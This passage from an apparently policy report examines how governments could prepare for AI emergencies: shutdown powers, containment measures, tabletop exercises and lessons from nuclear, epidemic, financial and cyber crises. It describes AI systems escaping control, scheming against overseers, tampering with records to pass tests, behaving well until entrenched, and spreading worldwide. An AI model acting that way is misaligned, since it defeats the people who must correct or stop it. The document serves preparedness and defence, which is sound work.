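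The break-in at Services Australia supports only part of the argument. It was a breach of a computer system, so the cyber arrangements suited it. They failed because nobody noticed the intrusion and OpenAI later reported it to a public mailbox. A crisis plan with a named contact at each developer might have shortened the delay caused by using the mailbox, but it would not have helped anyone notice the intrusion sooner.

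### How 24 countries compare

The broadest comparison so far is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Researchers from Beijing and the University of Cambridge led the work. They assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Australia, on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026.

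For incident response, the assessors looked for plans, coordination, exercises, reviews, real AI incidents handled since 2024, and records of systems restored or corrections checked. They used these six criteria to place each country in one of five tiers.

| Tier | What a country needs for incident response |
| --- | --- |
| S | A plan and a review, plus coordination arrangements or recovery records, plus an exercise or a real response |
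| A | A plan, plus coordination arrangements, a review or recovery records, plus an exercise or a real response |
| B | A plan, plus coordination arrangements, an exercise or a real response |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real response |
| D | None of the things that qualify for tier C |

About 40 per cent of the countries (nine or ten) reached tier S or A, which the World Internet Conference describes as "relatively stable arrangements". Both tiers require a plan that covers AI, so the result seems to contradict Grundy and Sadler's claim that only China has one. They wrote earlier, which may explain part of the difference. The assessors also accept a "response procedure", which could be a few pages in a cyber agency's manual, whereas Grundy and Sadler mean a national crisis plan.

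A government could reach even tier S without holding an exercise, if it had a plan, a coordination arrangement and a review of one real incident. That incident could be as minor as a faulty chatbot, and responding to it would be poor preparation for tracking an escaped model across several cloud providers. The six questions also do not cover how many people a response team has, what its budget is or how fast it can act.

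Countries did better at monitoring AI risks than at preparing to respond to them. Sixteen of the 24 reached one of the top two tiers for monitoring, but only six did for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Seven did for exchanging information and holding exercises across borders. That indicator is stricter, because both tiers require a country to have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. At least seven governments have therefore had some practice working with others, although an exercise about AI-written phishing emails would count as much as one about a stolen model.

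High-income countries were better prepared overall, but the three lower-income countries in the sample did about as well as the eight upper-middle-income ones. Three countries are too few to generalize from. The study excludes military AI, and the assessors warn that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of it.

The assessment is probably most reliable as a rough upper limit on public preparations. If more than half of a fairly prominent group of countries cannot show a plan, some coordination and some practical experience, other countries are unlikely to be better prepared.

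### Who may order a shutdown?

A government also needs the legal power to carry out its plan. The steps Grundy and Sadler list are restricting access to a model, pausing or rolling back a service, isolating affected systems and working with companies that supply compute. They want governments to decide beforehand who can authorise each step and to find out what else would stop working if it were taken.

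Few countries can show that they have and use powers to control how AI systems are deployed. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, only five reached the top tiers for this. Those tiers require arrangements for suspending, withdrawing or taking over a system, and a record of officials suspending, withdrawing or restricting one since 2024.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, worries that frightened officials will use emergency powers too readily. It cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this moderately or significantly likely. Its article is mainly about state governors, who in many states can declare an emergency over any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and can then suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over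 private property.

Cato wants legislatures to limit these powers before an AI emergency happens:

- **Trigger.** A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's internal warning would not be enough.
- **Approval.** A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it.
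- **Duration and scope.** Declarations would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need fresh evidence and another vote. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

The COVID-19 pandemic partly supports Cato's view. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both limits came after governors had used these powers and opinion had split along party lines.

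Both sides want the rules settled in advance, but they disagree about how much proof an official should need before giving the first order. Cato argues that its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours. This is true of the vote and the time limits, but the trigger, a finding by an independent body, could delay a governor. Hugging Face took about a week to learn whose system had attacked it, and an independent body might have taken just as long. Cato's example of a suitable finding is that AI has disrupted the power grid, by which time the damage has begun. Reporting laws that apply only after someone is hurt have the same weakness.

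A better rule would require less proof for orders that are brief and easy to reverse. An official might be able to pause one system for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, but need an independent finding to extend the pause. If an unnecessary pause would cost $20 million and a justified one would prevent $1 billion of damage, a pause is worth ordering when the chance that it is justified is above about 2 per cent. Seizing a data centre or shutting down a model that hospitals rely on should require much stronger evidence.

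The American order against Fable 5 in June shows why the later checks matter. The restrictions lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have forced the government to either win a vote or lift them sooner. An independent finding would have helped outsiders judge whether the danger was real. But the federal government issued that order, so limits on governors would not have applied to it. Governors also have limited reach, since the model might be running in another state or abroad.

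## What must a government be able to do, and can it be improvised?

A legal power to order a shutdown is of little use to a government that cannot find the right machines, reach their owner or keep hospitals working afterwards. Governments need to know which of these abilities they lack, but it is hard to list the abilities they need when nobody knows what the emergency will look like.

Most risk planning, including Britain's risk register, begins by estimating how likely each risk is. Mengesha and colleagues consider this a poor method for AI, because experts' forecasts of its progress differ by orders of magnitude. They favour capability-based planning, in which planners imagine many different emergencies, work out what the government would have to do in each, and look for the tasks that recur. For instance, someone will probably have to search a cloud provider's records whether a model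 escapes or a thief steals it.

Defence and homeland security planners already work out which capabilities they need by imagining emergencies, and the results depend heavily on which emergencies they choose. The United States once drew up a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list neglected other threats. Britain assessed all 23 of its emergency response capabilities in 2026 but had no set of AI scenarios to test them against.

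### How the pilot worked

In August 2026, Mengesha and four colleagues published a small trial of the method for AI. It covered four kinds of emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats.

The researchers described each kind of emergency by three yes-or-no features to get a varied set of scenarios. For loss of control, these were whether access to the AI was concentrated among a few actors, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations, and chose the most severe if several fitted. This produced 28 scenarios, though one of the paper's charts gives 29.

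They then listed 65 capabilities, such as containing a deployed model. Raters answer five questions about each capability in each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it change the outcome?
- How much harm would it do to other people?

The second question is whether a government can improvise. Raters divide the scenario into moments and find the earliest one when a well-meaning government would know it should act and could reach the target. They then ask whether a government that was not ready at that moment could still catch up before the delay made the measure less effective or more harmful. If an escaped model would take two days to spread beyond one cloud provider, a government that could assemble a team and get a court order in a day would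 pass, while one that needed a week would fail even if its team was excellent.

### What the ratings suggest

According to the ratings, a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the response demanded and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent in loss-of-control scenarios, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. This makes sense, since governments already have laboratories, hospitals and cyber teams, whereas tracking down an escaped model would be new to almost any agency.

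Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of 12 independent tasks would succeed at all of them only about 28 per cent of the time. Few capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios, so a government could more easily make up for a failure.

The researchers also ranked the measures in several ways. Mobilising institutions, for example by convening an emergency committee, and acting jointly with other countries came near the top in most rankings, because they help in many scenarios and rarely do much harm. But when the researchers counted only measures that could change the course of a crisis without unacceptable downsides, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a deployed model qualified in 32 per cent, more than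 any other measure.

All these figures are weak evidence. The researchers did the rating themselves, covering only 13 of their 65 capabilities with at most two raters for each. They call the results preliminary and say they do not hold them strongly. If the 13 are unusually specialised, the full list would look easier to improvise. The raters also assumed that the government lacked any other capability that would have helped with the one being rated, which probably made improvisation look harder than it would be. They had in mind a generally competent government, not any particular country.

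Leaving out likelihood also has a drawback, because every scenario then counts equally. A scenario about self-improving AI affects the results as much as one about an ordinary cyberattack, and adding three more about self-improvement would change the priorities. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this. A finance minister who can afford only five of the 65 capabilities would still want to know which emergencies are most likely.

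The 2026 incidents suggest that people can improvise some parts of a response well. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack, its staff switched to an open-weight model and finished the analysis in hours. But they already had security experts, suitable computers and control of the machines under attack. A government department without these could not have acquired them in a weekend.

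As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend that a government name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which working relationships it already has with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. Both steps seem worthwhile even if most of the pilot's numbers turn out to be wrong.

### Six ways to contain the harm

Governments have practised containment less than any other part of AI emergency response. It can mean acting on the AI system or protecting whatever the system might attack.

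| Measure | Who can do it | Cost to bystanders | Why open-weight models and foreign data centres limit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off compute | The data centre's owner or cloud provider, sometimes under a government order | Other customers of the data centre may lose service | A government cannot order a foreign data centre to close, and small open-weight models run on ordinary computers |
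| Withdraw a deployed model | The developer, sometimes under a government order | Everyone who relies on the model loses it | Downloaded copies keep working, at home and abroad |
| Isolate networks | Each network's operator, or national authorities where the law allows | People may lose access to payments, records and communications | Copies already inside the network keep running, as do machines abroad |
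| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued the passwords or digital keys | Legitimate users and programs are locked out | Foreign companies must revoke the ones they issued, and an open-weight model can keep looking for others |
| Patch software | Its developers write the fix and its operators install it | Services may go down, especially if the fix is faulty | Attackers can use unpatched machines abroad and search for new flaws with open-weight models |
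| Keep essential services running | Hospitals, utilities and other operators, with government support | Mainly the expense of backups | Backups may themselves depend on foreign data centres |

Cutting off compute and withdrawing a model work only if someone can reach the system. The other measures protect the targets whatever is attacking them. A stolen password stops working once its issuer cancels it, whether the intruder is using an open-weight model in Frankfurt or a closed one in California. Countries without frontier developers or large data centres can therefore do most of the protective work themselves.

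#### Powers to stop a system

Few laws clearly specify who may stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system could restart. The United States has no federal law designed for stopping AI systems, so the government used export controls when it acted against Fable 5 in June. Perez argues that governments should have emergency authority over the infrastructure on which AI runs, and that those who run AI agents should have a duty to maintain the means of stopping them.

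But legal authority would not be enough for the emergencies that matter most here, because a minister might have the power to halt an AI agent when nobody has built a way to do it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional in cases of economic or informational harm, and mostly technical in cases of physical harm or those involving AI agents. Most reported incidents are much smaller than an extreme emergency, so the exact percentage may not carry over.

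#### Withdrawing part of a model

The June order against Fable 5 cut off every user, including people who had done nothing wrong. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique that had worried the government.

A more limited response might have been possible. Perez explains that Fable already passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. If Anthropic had prepared a way to divert more of them, it might have reduced the danger while leaving the model available for office work and ordinary programming. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare quick and flexible containment measures, and diverting requests would be a good example. It would not help if the model itself were acting dangerously, or if someone had stolen the weights.

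#### Cutting off computers and keeping them off

The disruption caused by cutting off compute may increase suddenly as an AI system spreads. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre, class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure such as a cloud region or a national network, and class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including power, on a large scale. Gruetzemacher doubts that many incidents would require closing only two or three data centres, since a system that had got beyond one would probably have spread widely. If so, a delay of a few hours could mean disrupting a whole region's hospitals, shops and banks instead of switching off one building.

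After switching the computers off, responders must still make sure that the system cannot resume when the computers come back on. Gruetzemacher calls this "threat neutralization" and separates it from containment. If responders restore service too early, the threat may return. OpenAI took ten days to find one saved version of its model on its own systems. A similar search across many companies' computers could take much longer, and everyone who relied on those computers would have to wait.

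Gruetzemacher suggests that a drastic measure becomes justified once the damage from an incident exceeds roughly the damage the measure would cause. This comparison is sensible, but officials should count the harm they expect as well as the harm already done. An escaped model might cause $1 million of damage on its first day and $10 billion in its first month, so it would be much better to act on the first day.

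#### Locks, repairs and backups

The protective measures are more familiar, and most are cheaper. If responders cancel only the credentials they know an intruder has, they may miss others the intruder has. Cancelling every credential at once would avoid that, but it could stop the automated programs that pay salaries or order medicines.

Patching depends on thousands of separate operators, as the PHP emergency showed, and governments usually have more power over their own departments than over private companies. Installing fixes quickly can also be risky. The update that disabled many computers in July 2024 came from a security company, so an operator may reasonably want to test a fix before installing it in a hospital.

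Keeping essential services running makes every other measure easier to use, though it does nothing to stop an AI system itself. In the earlier example, officials needed to be at least 33 per cent sure of a threat before ordering a shutdown that would cost $500 million if they were wrong. If backup systems cut that cost to $100 million, officials need to be only about 9 per cent sure. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they know that people will still have food, medicine and power.

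### Automatic switches and human decisions

Some emergencies may unfold too quickly for officials to meet before responding. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when they exceed safety limits. Gruetzemacher proposes similar "circuit breakers" for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI agents interact faster than people can follow. If a system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher proposes that officials take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

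Responders may not know what kind of emergency they are facing. A security engineer who found one of OpenAI's July agents would have had trouble classifying it, because the agent might have been both trying to pass a test and interested in tampering with its records. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap but does not explain how to tell them apart during detection.

As with emergency orders, ease of reversal may be a better guide. An automatic switch could pause a research test or cut one agent's internet access, because a false alarm would waste little more than a few hours' work. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect the system if the breakers themselves fail. That rule suits a laboratory but not an AI system helping to run an intensive care unit, unless staff can take over immediately. Gruetzemacher also considers automatic switches generally unsuitable for shutting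 down critical infrastructure on a large scale, because a false alarm could be catastrophic.

People may not use a stop switch even when one is available. Perez describes how a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026 and his clothing caught in the steps. People walked past a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes without pressing it before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. An AI alarm would usually go to trained staff rather than passers-by, but OpenAI's staff also saw an alert in June and let the test continue.

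Staff need to know in advance what should make them act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including an AI system scheming against its overseers or manipulating its operators. Engineers and executives are meant to agree on a response before the signs reach a critical level. Some of these signs would be hard to measure, so companies would still have to decide how much scheming justifies stopping a valuable project.

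### What happened when people rehearsed

Simulations give some idea of how officials would use these measures. On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise in Washington about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. Participants had ambiguous intelligence. As the exercise went on, they saw signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and indications that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

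In the exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played foreign governments and US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department. They had to decide which reports to believe, how to contain the system and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events and doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered them all. His doubt is a good argument against writing a separate manual for every scenario, and capability-based planning tries to solve roughly this problem. The institute concluded that existing crisis arrangements may not suit such fast and ambiguous threats, but its short account includes no measurements of how the teams performed.

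*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail four exercises that the research organisation RAND began running in spring 2025. In each two-hour exercise, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants across the four exercises, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

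In the story, the officials first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

Participants' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If an uncontrolled AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They felt the United States could not easily do both, so a wrong guess during that first week might have made the right response much harder later.

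The participants did find some measures that would be useful whoever was responsible. Officials could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They could begin before investigators had found the source, as Hugging Face did in July.

But the participants thought the government would be bad at shutting systems down. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, which infrastructure to disconnect first or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. Private companies, some foreign, had built and sold many of the machines. Most people with the skills to analyse an AI agent quickly also worked for companies, so the government would have needed their help.

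Participants in the exercises wanted backups for finance, food and health care, a detailed plan written before the crisis, and a private channel to China for discussing an uncontrolled AI system. In one exercise, they realised that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and computer networks. Officials would therefore need another secure way to talk, and a contact list that was also stored outside those networks.

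The groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on what people should do. Some participants thought citizens might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. If a government gave unclear instructions, people could destroy both.

These exercises are better at revealing missing plans than at predicting whether a response would succeed. RAND wrote the scenario, including the week of uncertainty and the agents' worldwide spread, and two-thirds of the participants were not officials. Nobody tested whether the measures participants preferred would work. Still, their wish for preparation is consistent with the pilot's ratings and the slow search for the culprit in July, and these three pieces of evidence have different weaknesses.

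### Could anything stop a very capable system?

Some people argue that this planning is pointless because a system intelligent enough to escape would also foresee the response and defeat it. Gruetzemacher thinks this belief helps explain why so few researchers have worked on managing a loss of control.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States might do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. None of the three options it examined looked reliable.

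The most extreme option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions, and buildings would still shield many computers. The pulses could wreck the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

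Shutting down the internet would also do enormous harm, and it probably would not work because the internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, as well as hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only hold the AI system back, and people would then have to coordinate to remove it without the internet.

The last option was to release other AI programs to hunt the system down or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considers this more promising than the others but highly speculative. A program powerful enough to succeed might itself escape control.

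This is good evidence against relying on a dramatic last resort. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary containment, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres. Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most, but that countries could act faster and with less damage if they planned together beforehand.

The objection also treats capability as the only thing that matters. Gruetzemacher considers how firmly a hostile system has established itself as well, which gives four cases:

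| | Not yet established | Firmly established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Less capable** | It resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | Many simple copies have spread and are hard to eradicate |
| **Highly capable** | It has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify | It controls important resources and has prepared for countermeasures |

The objection is strongest when a highly capable system is firmly established. One that has only just escaped may still be vulnerable for a short time, and preparation could make the most difference then. A more capable system might be harder to remove than the July agents were, but their case shows that a system can escape without becoming unstoppable.

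A clever system might behave well until it was firmly established. Emergency responders could do little about this because they would see no emergency. Companies and governments would therefore have to limit in advance what the system could reach. A system without access to payments or power stations would have to gain that access first, and people might notice the attempt. *The Loss of Control Playbook* concentrates on outside factors, such as a system's access and where and why people use it, because researchers still understand too little about how a model's own abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

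Response capacity can be worth having even if it would usually fail. Suppose that 60 per cent of serious losses of control are impossible to contain. A prepared government that could contain three-quarters of the rest would prevent 30 per cent of the disasters, while an unprepared one that could contain only a quarter of the rest would prevent 10 per cent. The true figures are unknown, and money spent on prevention might do more good. But preparation is worthless only if almost every case is impossible to contain, or if governments would do just as well by improvising.

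Preparation might also reduce the number of hopeless cases. Gruetzemacher suggests designing robots to stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their permission, and giving power stations a manual shutdown that software cannot override. An AI system could still try to deceive the person at the switch, and many such measures would do little unless most countries adopted them. Gruetzemacher argues that they would be politically easier than slowing AI development. They may be, but Gruetzemacher also notes that no state has yet acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

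## How do other fields handle emergencies that cross borders?

Nuclear regulators, health officials, central bankers and computer security teams have all had to decide who warns whom, how quickly, and what help follows, and they have done so in quite different ways.

| Field | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | Help that follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear accidents | A radioactive release, actual or likely, that could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith" | The country where the accident happened | Experts and equipment, if a country asks for them |
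| Epidemics | A listed disease, or an event that meets two of four tests | 24 hours after the country has assessed the event | The country reports, and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | Advice to all countries, and expert teams if the affected country accepts them |
| Financial crises | None fixed in advance | None between countries | Central banks and finance ministries | Emergency loans, including foreign currency |
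| Cyber incidents (EU rules) | Serious disruption or damage | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | The organisation under attack reports, and a national team advises | Technical advice and warnings to others |

### Nuclear accidents

Governments adopted two treaties in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* covers warnings, and the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* covers help.

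The country where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of its time, place and nature. It does not need to confirm the cause first, because the treaty requires only the "assumed or established cause". As information becomes available, it must also share weather data, radiation measurements and whatever else would help those countries protect themselves. Every member must keep a contact point open at all hours.

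Under the nuclear assistance convention, help comes only on request, but a country may ask for it even if the accident happened elsewhere. The convention settles in advance many legal questions that might otherwise be disputed during the emergency. The country that asked for help directs the work on its own territory. Foreign experts have immunity from prosecution for what they do on duty, and the host government deals with any claims against them. Both sides must protect confidential information. A country may opt out of the rules on immunity and claims when it joins, which makes joining easier but leaves some legal questions to be settled later. The treaty has 131 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

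The IAEA runs an emergency centre with 29 permanent staff and more than 200 on standby. According to the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, Japan sent a message just over an hour after a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the country on 1 January 2024, warning that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. By midday it had reported that all six were operating normally, and other countries received the update within seconds. Messages like these exercise the staff and equipment even when nothing is wrong.

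The system also coped with an attack. On 17 May 2026, a drone strike set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and one reactor had to rely on emergency diesel generators. The government told the IAEA the same day that radiation was normal, according to The Zambian Observer's *Radiation normal after drone strike near UAE nuclear plant, IAEA informed*. An IAEA mission later praised the operator's response, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA commends UAE's emergency response to May 17 Barakah nuclear plant incident* (2026). That praise deserves some caution because the UAE had requested the mission and its state news agency supplied the story.

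International emergency response is harder when a government has something to hide. On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Italy alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network of scientists in 22 countries, to radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. Scientists in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported the same substance that day. On 7 October, the IAEA asked 43 countries for their measurements and any known source. On 23 November, it announced that none of them had declared an accident or knew the source.

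Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, used more than 1,100 air measurements to trace the 2017 ruthenium release to the southern Urals in Russia, possibly to the Mayak nuclear complex. They found no other radioactive substances, which ruled out a reactor accident and suggested that the ruthenium came from reprocessing spent fuel. Mayak denied responsibility, and Russian officials suggested that a satellite had burnt up, although space organisations knew of none that had gone missing. An international commission met twice in 2018 but reached no joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, regretted. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, found that the material was consistent with civilian activity.

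The French regulator ASN noted in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although the 1986 convention required the source country to do so. A government might dispute that duty, because it depends on danger to another country and even the highest level measured in Europe was harmless. Yet food within a few tens of kilometres of the source may have exceeded European contamination limits, so an accident could be serious at home and still arguably fall outside the treaty. Outsiders detected the release and roughly located its source without the responsible country's help, but they could not make any country admit to it.

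### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, leave officials less room to decide that an event does not count. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new type. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
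- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Officials can answer the questions before anyone has identified the disease. They have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it, so a government can take three days to warn WHO and still comply with the rules.

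WHO can ask a government to verify reports from the press or other unofficial sources, which the IAEA could not do in 2017. The government should give a first reply within 24 hours. The director-general, advised by a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare an international emergency, and can do so even if the affected country objects. But WHO cannot force a country to admit its experts or follow its advice.

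The COVID-19 pandemic tested these arrangements. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement from health officials in Wuhan about cases of unexplained pneumonia. WHO asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January. In the week before the declaration, confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 to about 7,800, although wider testing explains part of the increase.

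The independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January rather than 30 January. It also found that many countries wasted all of February waiting to see what would happen. This makes the delay seem less important, because governments that ignored the declaration on 30 January might well have ignored an earlier one too. Countries then responded in different ways. China sealed off whole cities, Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, and New Zealand kept the virus out for a time. Chatham House calls the global response "reactive improvisation" and cites estimates of between 19.2 million and 36.3 million excess deaths, against an official toll of just over 7 million.

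WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that threatens to overwhelm health systems in many countries. Each government must also name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and a new committee of member states will help countries comply. The United States rejected the amendments. The higher level may make an ordinary emergency easier to declare, since doing so would no longer imply that the worst was coming. It does not address the problem of governments that wait to act after an emergency is declared. Chatham House argues that a separate Pandemic Agreement provides either no guidance or only non-binding guidance on important matters such as fair access to vaccines and steady funding.

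### Financial crises

No treaty obliges a government to warn others of a financial crisis. When the international response works, it works because a few central banks can supply enormous sums within days and their staff already know one another.

In 2007 many European banks held dollar assets that they had bought with short-term dollar loans. Lenders grew frightened and stopped renewing the loans, so the banks needed dollars, which the European Central Bank could not create. The US Federal Reserve could create them, but it was badly placed to judge whether a bank in Frankfurt would repay. Central banks dealt with this through swap lines, which work in four steps:

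1. The Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars and receives that bank's currency of equal value.
2. Both agree to reverse the exchange on a fixed date at the same exchange rate.
3. The other central bank lends the dollars to banks that it supervises or knows well, and bears the loss if one of them fails to repay.
4. On the agreed date, it returns the dollars with interest.

The Federal Reserve opened the first swap lines of the financial crisis in December 2007, for up to $24 billion. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it enlarged them and added others, and 14 central banks had access by the end of October. Their borrowing peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008, and they repaid all of it. The lines did not prevent a deep recession, but they let foreign banks pay their dollar debts without selling off their assets all at once.

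Markets panicked again in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Europe and the United States. The Federal Reserve made its permanent swap lines with five central banks cheaper on 15 March, and on 19 March it reopened temporary lines with the same nine others that had joined in 2008. Restoring the network took four days, compared with more than ten months to assemble it the first time, because the lawyers could copy the earlier contracts and everyone involved already knew what a swap line was.

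Central banks can refuse this help. Iceland sought a currency swap line in 2008 and did not get one, and its three largest banks failed that October. The banks were so large compared with the country's economy that a swap line might not have saved them. Chatham House complains that poorer countries had little say in the reforms that followed, although the crisis had hurt them too.

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009, coordinates financial rules and watches for new dangers, but it cannot give orders. Banks that score above set thresholds for size and interconnection automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital. Each of the largest banks has a crisis management group, in which its home regulators and main foreign regulators plan for its failure.

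Regulators had such a plan for Credit Suisse when depositors fled the bank in March 2023. The Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by a rival, UBS, on Sunday 19 March, before Asian markets opened. The Financial Stability Board's review found that the plan would have been feasible and that years of joint preparation had helped the regulators cooperate. However, the board was judging its own framework, and the plan remains partly untested because it was never used.

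### Cyber incidents

Most countries have a national computer security incident response team, which collects reports of attacks, warns likely victims and advises on repairs. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first such team in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. The teams share technical clues with one another, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. They can generally advise a company but not command it, and no worldwide treaty requires one government to warn another of an attack.

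Duties to report fall mostly on the victims. EU law gives operators of essential services 24 hours to send an early warning, and the national team should reply within another 24 hours where possible. Financial firms must report sooner, within four hours of classing an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. They classify incidents using measurable thresholds. Those listed by Gomez and colleagues include more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption lasting over 24 hours, and effects in two or more member states.

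The WannaCry attack began on 12 May 2017. The program encrypted files, demanded payment in bitcoin and copied itself to other machines through a flaw in Windows, without anyone having to open an attachment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Chatham House. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the attack.

In England the attack affected 34 per cent of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services. Some shut down their own systems because central advice had not come soon enough. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it with local organisations. Trusts reported the attack to various bodies, including the local police. Without email, staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. The attack cost the health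 service £92 million and about $8 billion worldwide.

A security researcher largely stopped the spread that same day. WannaCry checked whether a particular web address existed and shut down if it did. The researcher registered the address to track the infection, without knowing that this would halt it. Files already encrypted stayed encrypted. Versions without the check soon appeared, but they did much less damage. The British and American governments formally blamed North Korea in December, seven months later.

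Chatham House considers informal information sharing during the attack agile and effective. The audit is more critical, but both accounts may be right, because the experts were talking to one another while many hospitals did not know whom to call. The technical success also depended on an unusual weakness in the malware, which responders should not expect to find in the next attack.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

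| Emergency | How fast it develops | Whether outsiders can detect it | Who owns the technology | Military value | Whether anyone can recall the hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear accident | Hours to days | Usually, from radiation | States and licensed companies | High for weapons, low for most power reactors | No, but the source stays put and the radiation decays |
| Epidemic | Days to months | Usually, once patients seek care | Nobody owns a natural virus | Low for most diseases | No, but isolation and vaccines can stop the spread |
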